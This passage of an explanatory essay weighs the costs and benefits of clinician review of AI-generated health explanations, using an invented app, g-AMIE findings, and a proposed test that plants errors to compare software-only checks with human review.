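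Review can also delay or withhold useful explanations. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Someone who can't get an appointment may depend on an app's explanation. In the invented app, 99% of users get their narrative at once, and the rest get their readings while they wait for it. But about 1,000 people a day wait for an explanation that was sound. A suspension affects everyone, which is a good argument for suspending one type of statement at a time.

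### Better models with little human review

A company could instead spend the money on a better model and automatic checks. This alternative is worth taking seriously because models are improving quickly and reviewers worsened more of g-AMIE's diagnoses than they improved. In the invented app, reviewers spend about 14 hours reading flagged narratives for each misleading one they catch, which costs about $1,400. If a new model made serious errors only once in a million narratives and the filter stayed the same, each catch would take about 1,400 hours and cost about $140,000. If reviewers also worsened one in every 1,000 sound narratives they read, they would worsen about 21 for each misleading one they caught, and routine review would be very hard to justify.

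It is hard to know whether the error rate has fallen that far, because neither a low number of complaints nor a good autorater score would prove it. The company could plant the same errors in two streams, one that only software checks and one that clinicians also check. If the software alone catches as many errors and makes fewer good narratives worse, the company should stop sending flagged narratives to clinicians. It would still need a few experts to write new test errors, decide what conclusions a week of readings can support, and phone users who never complained.
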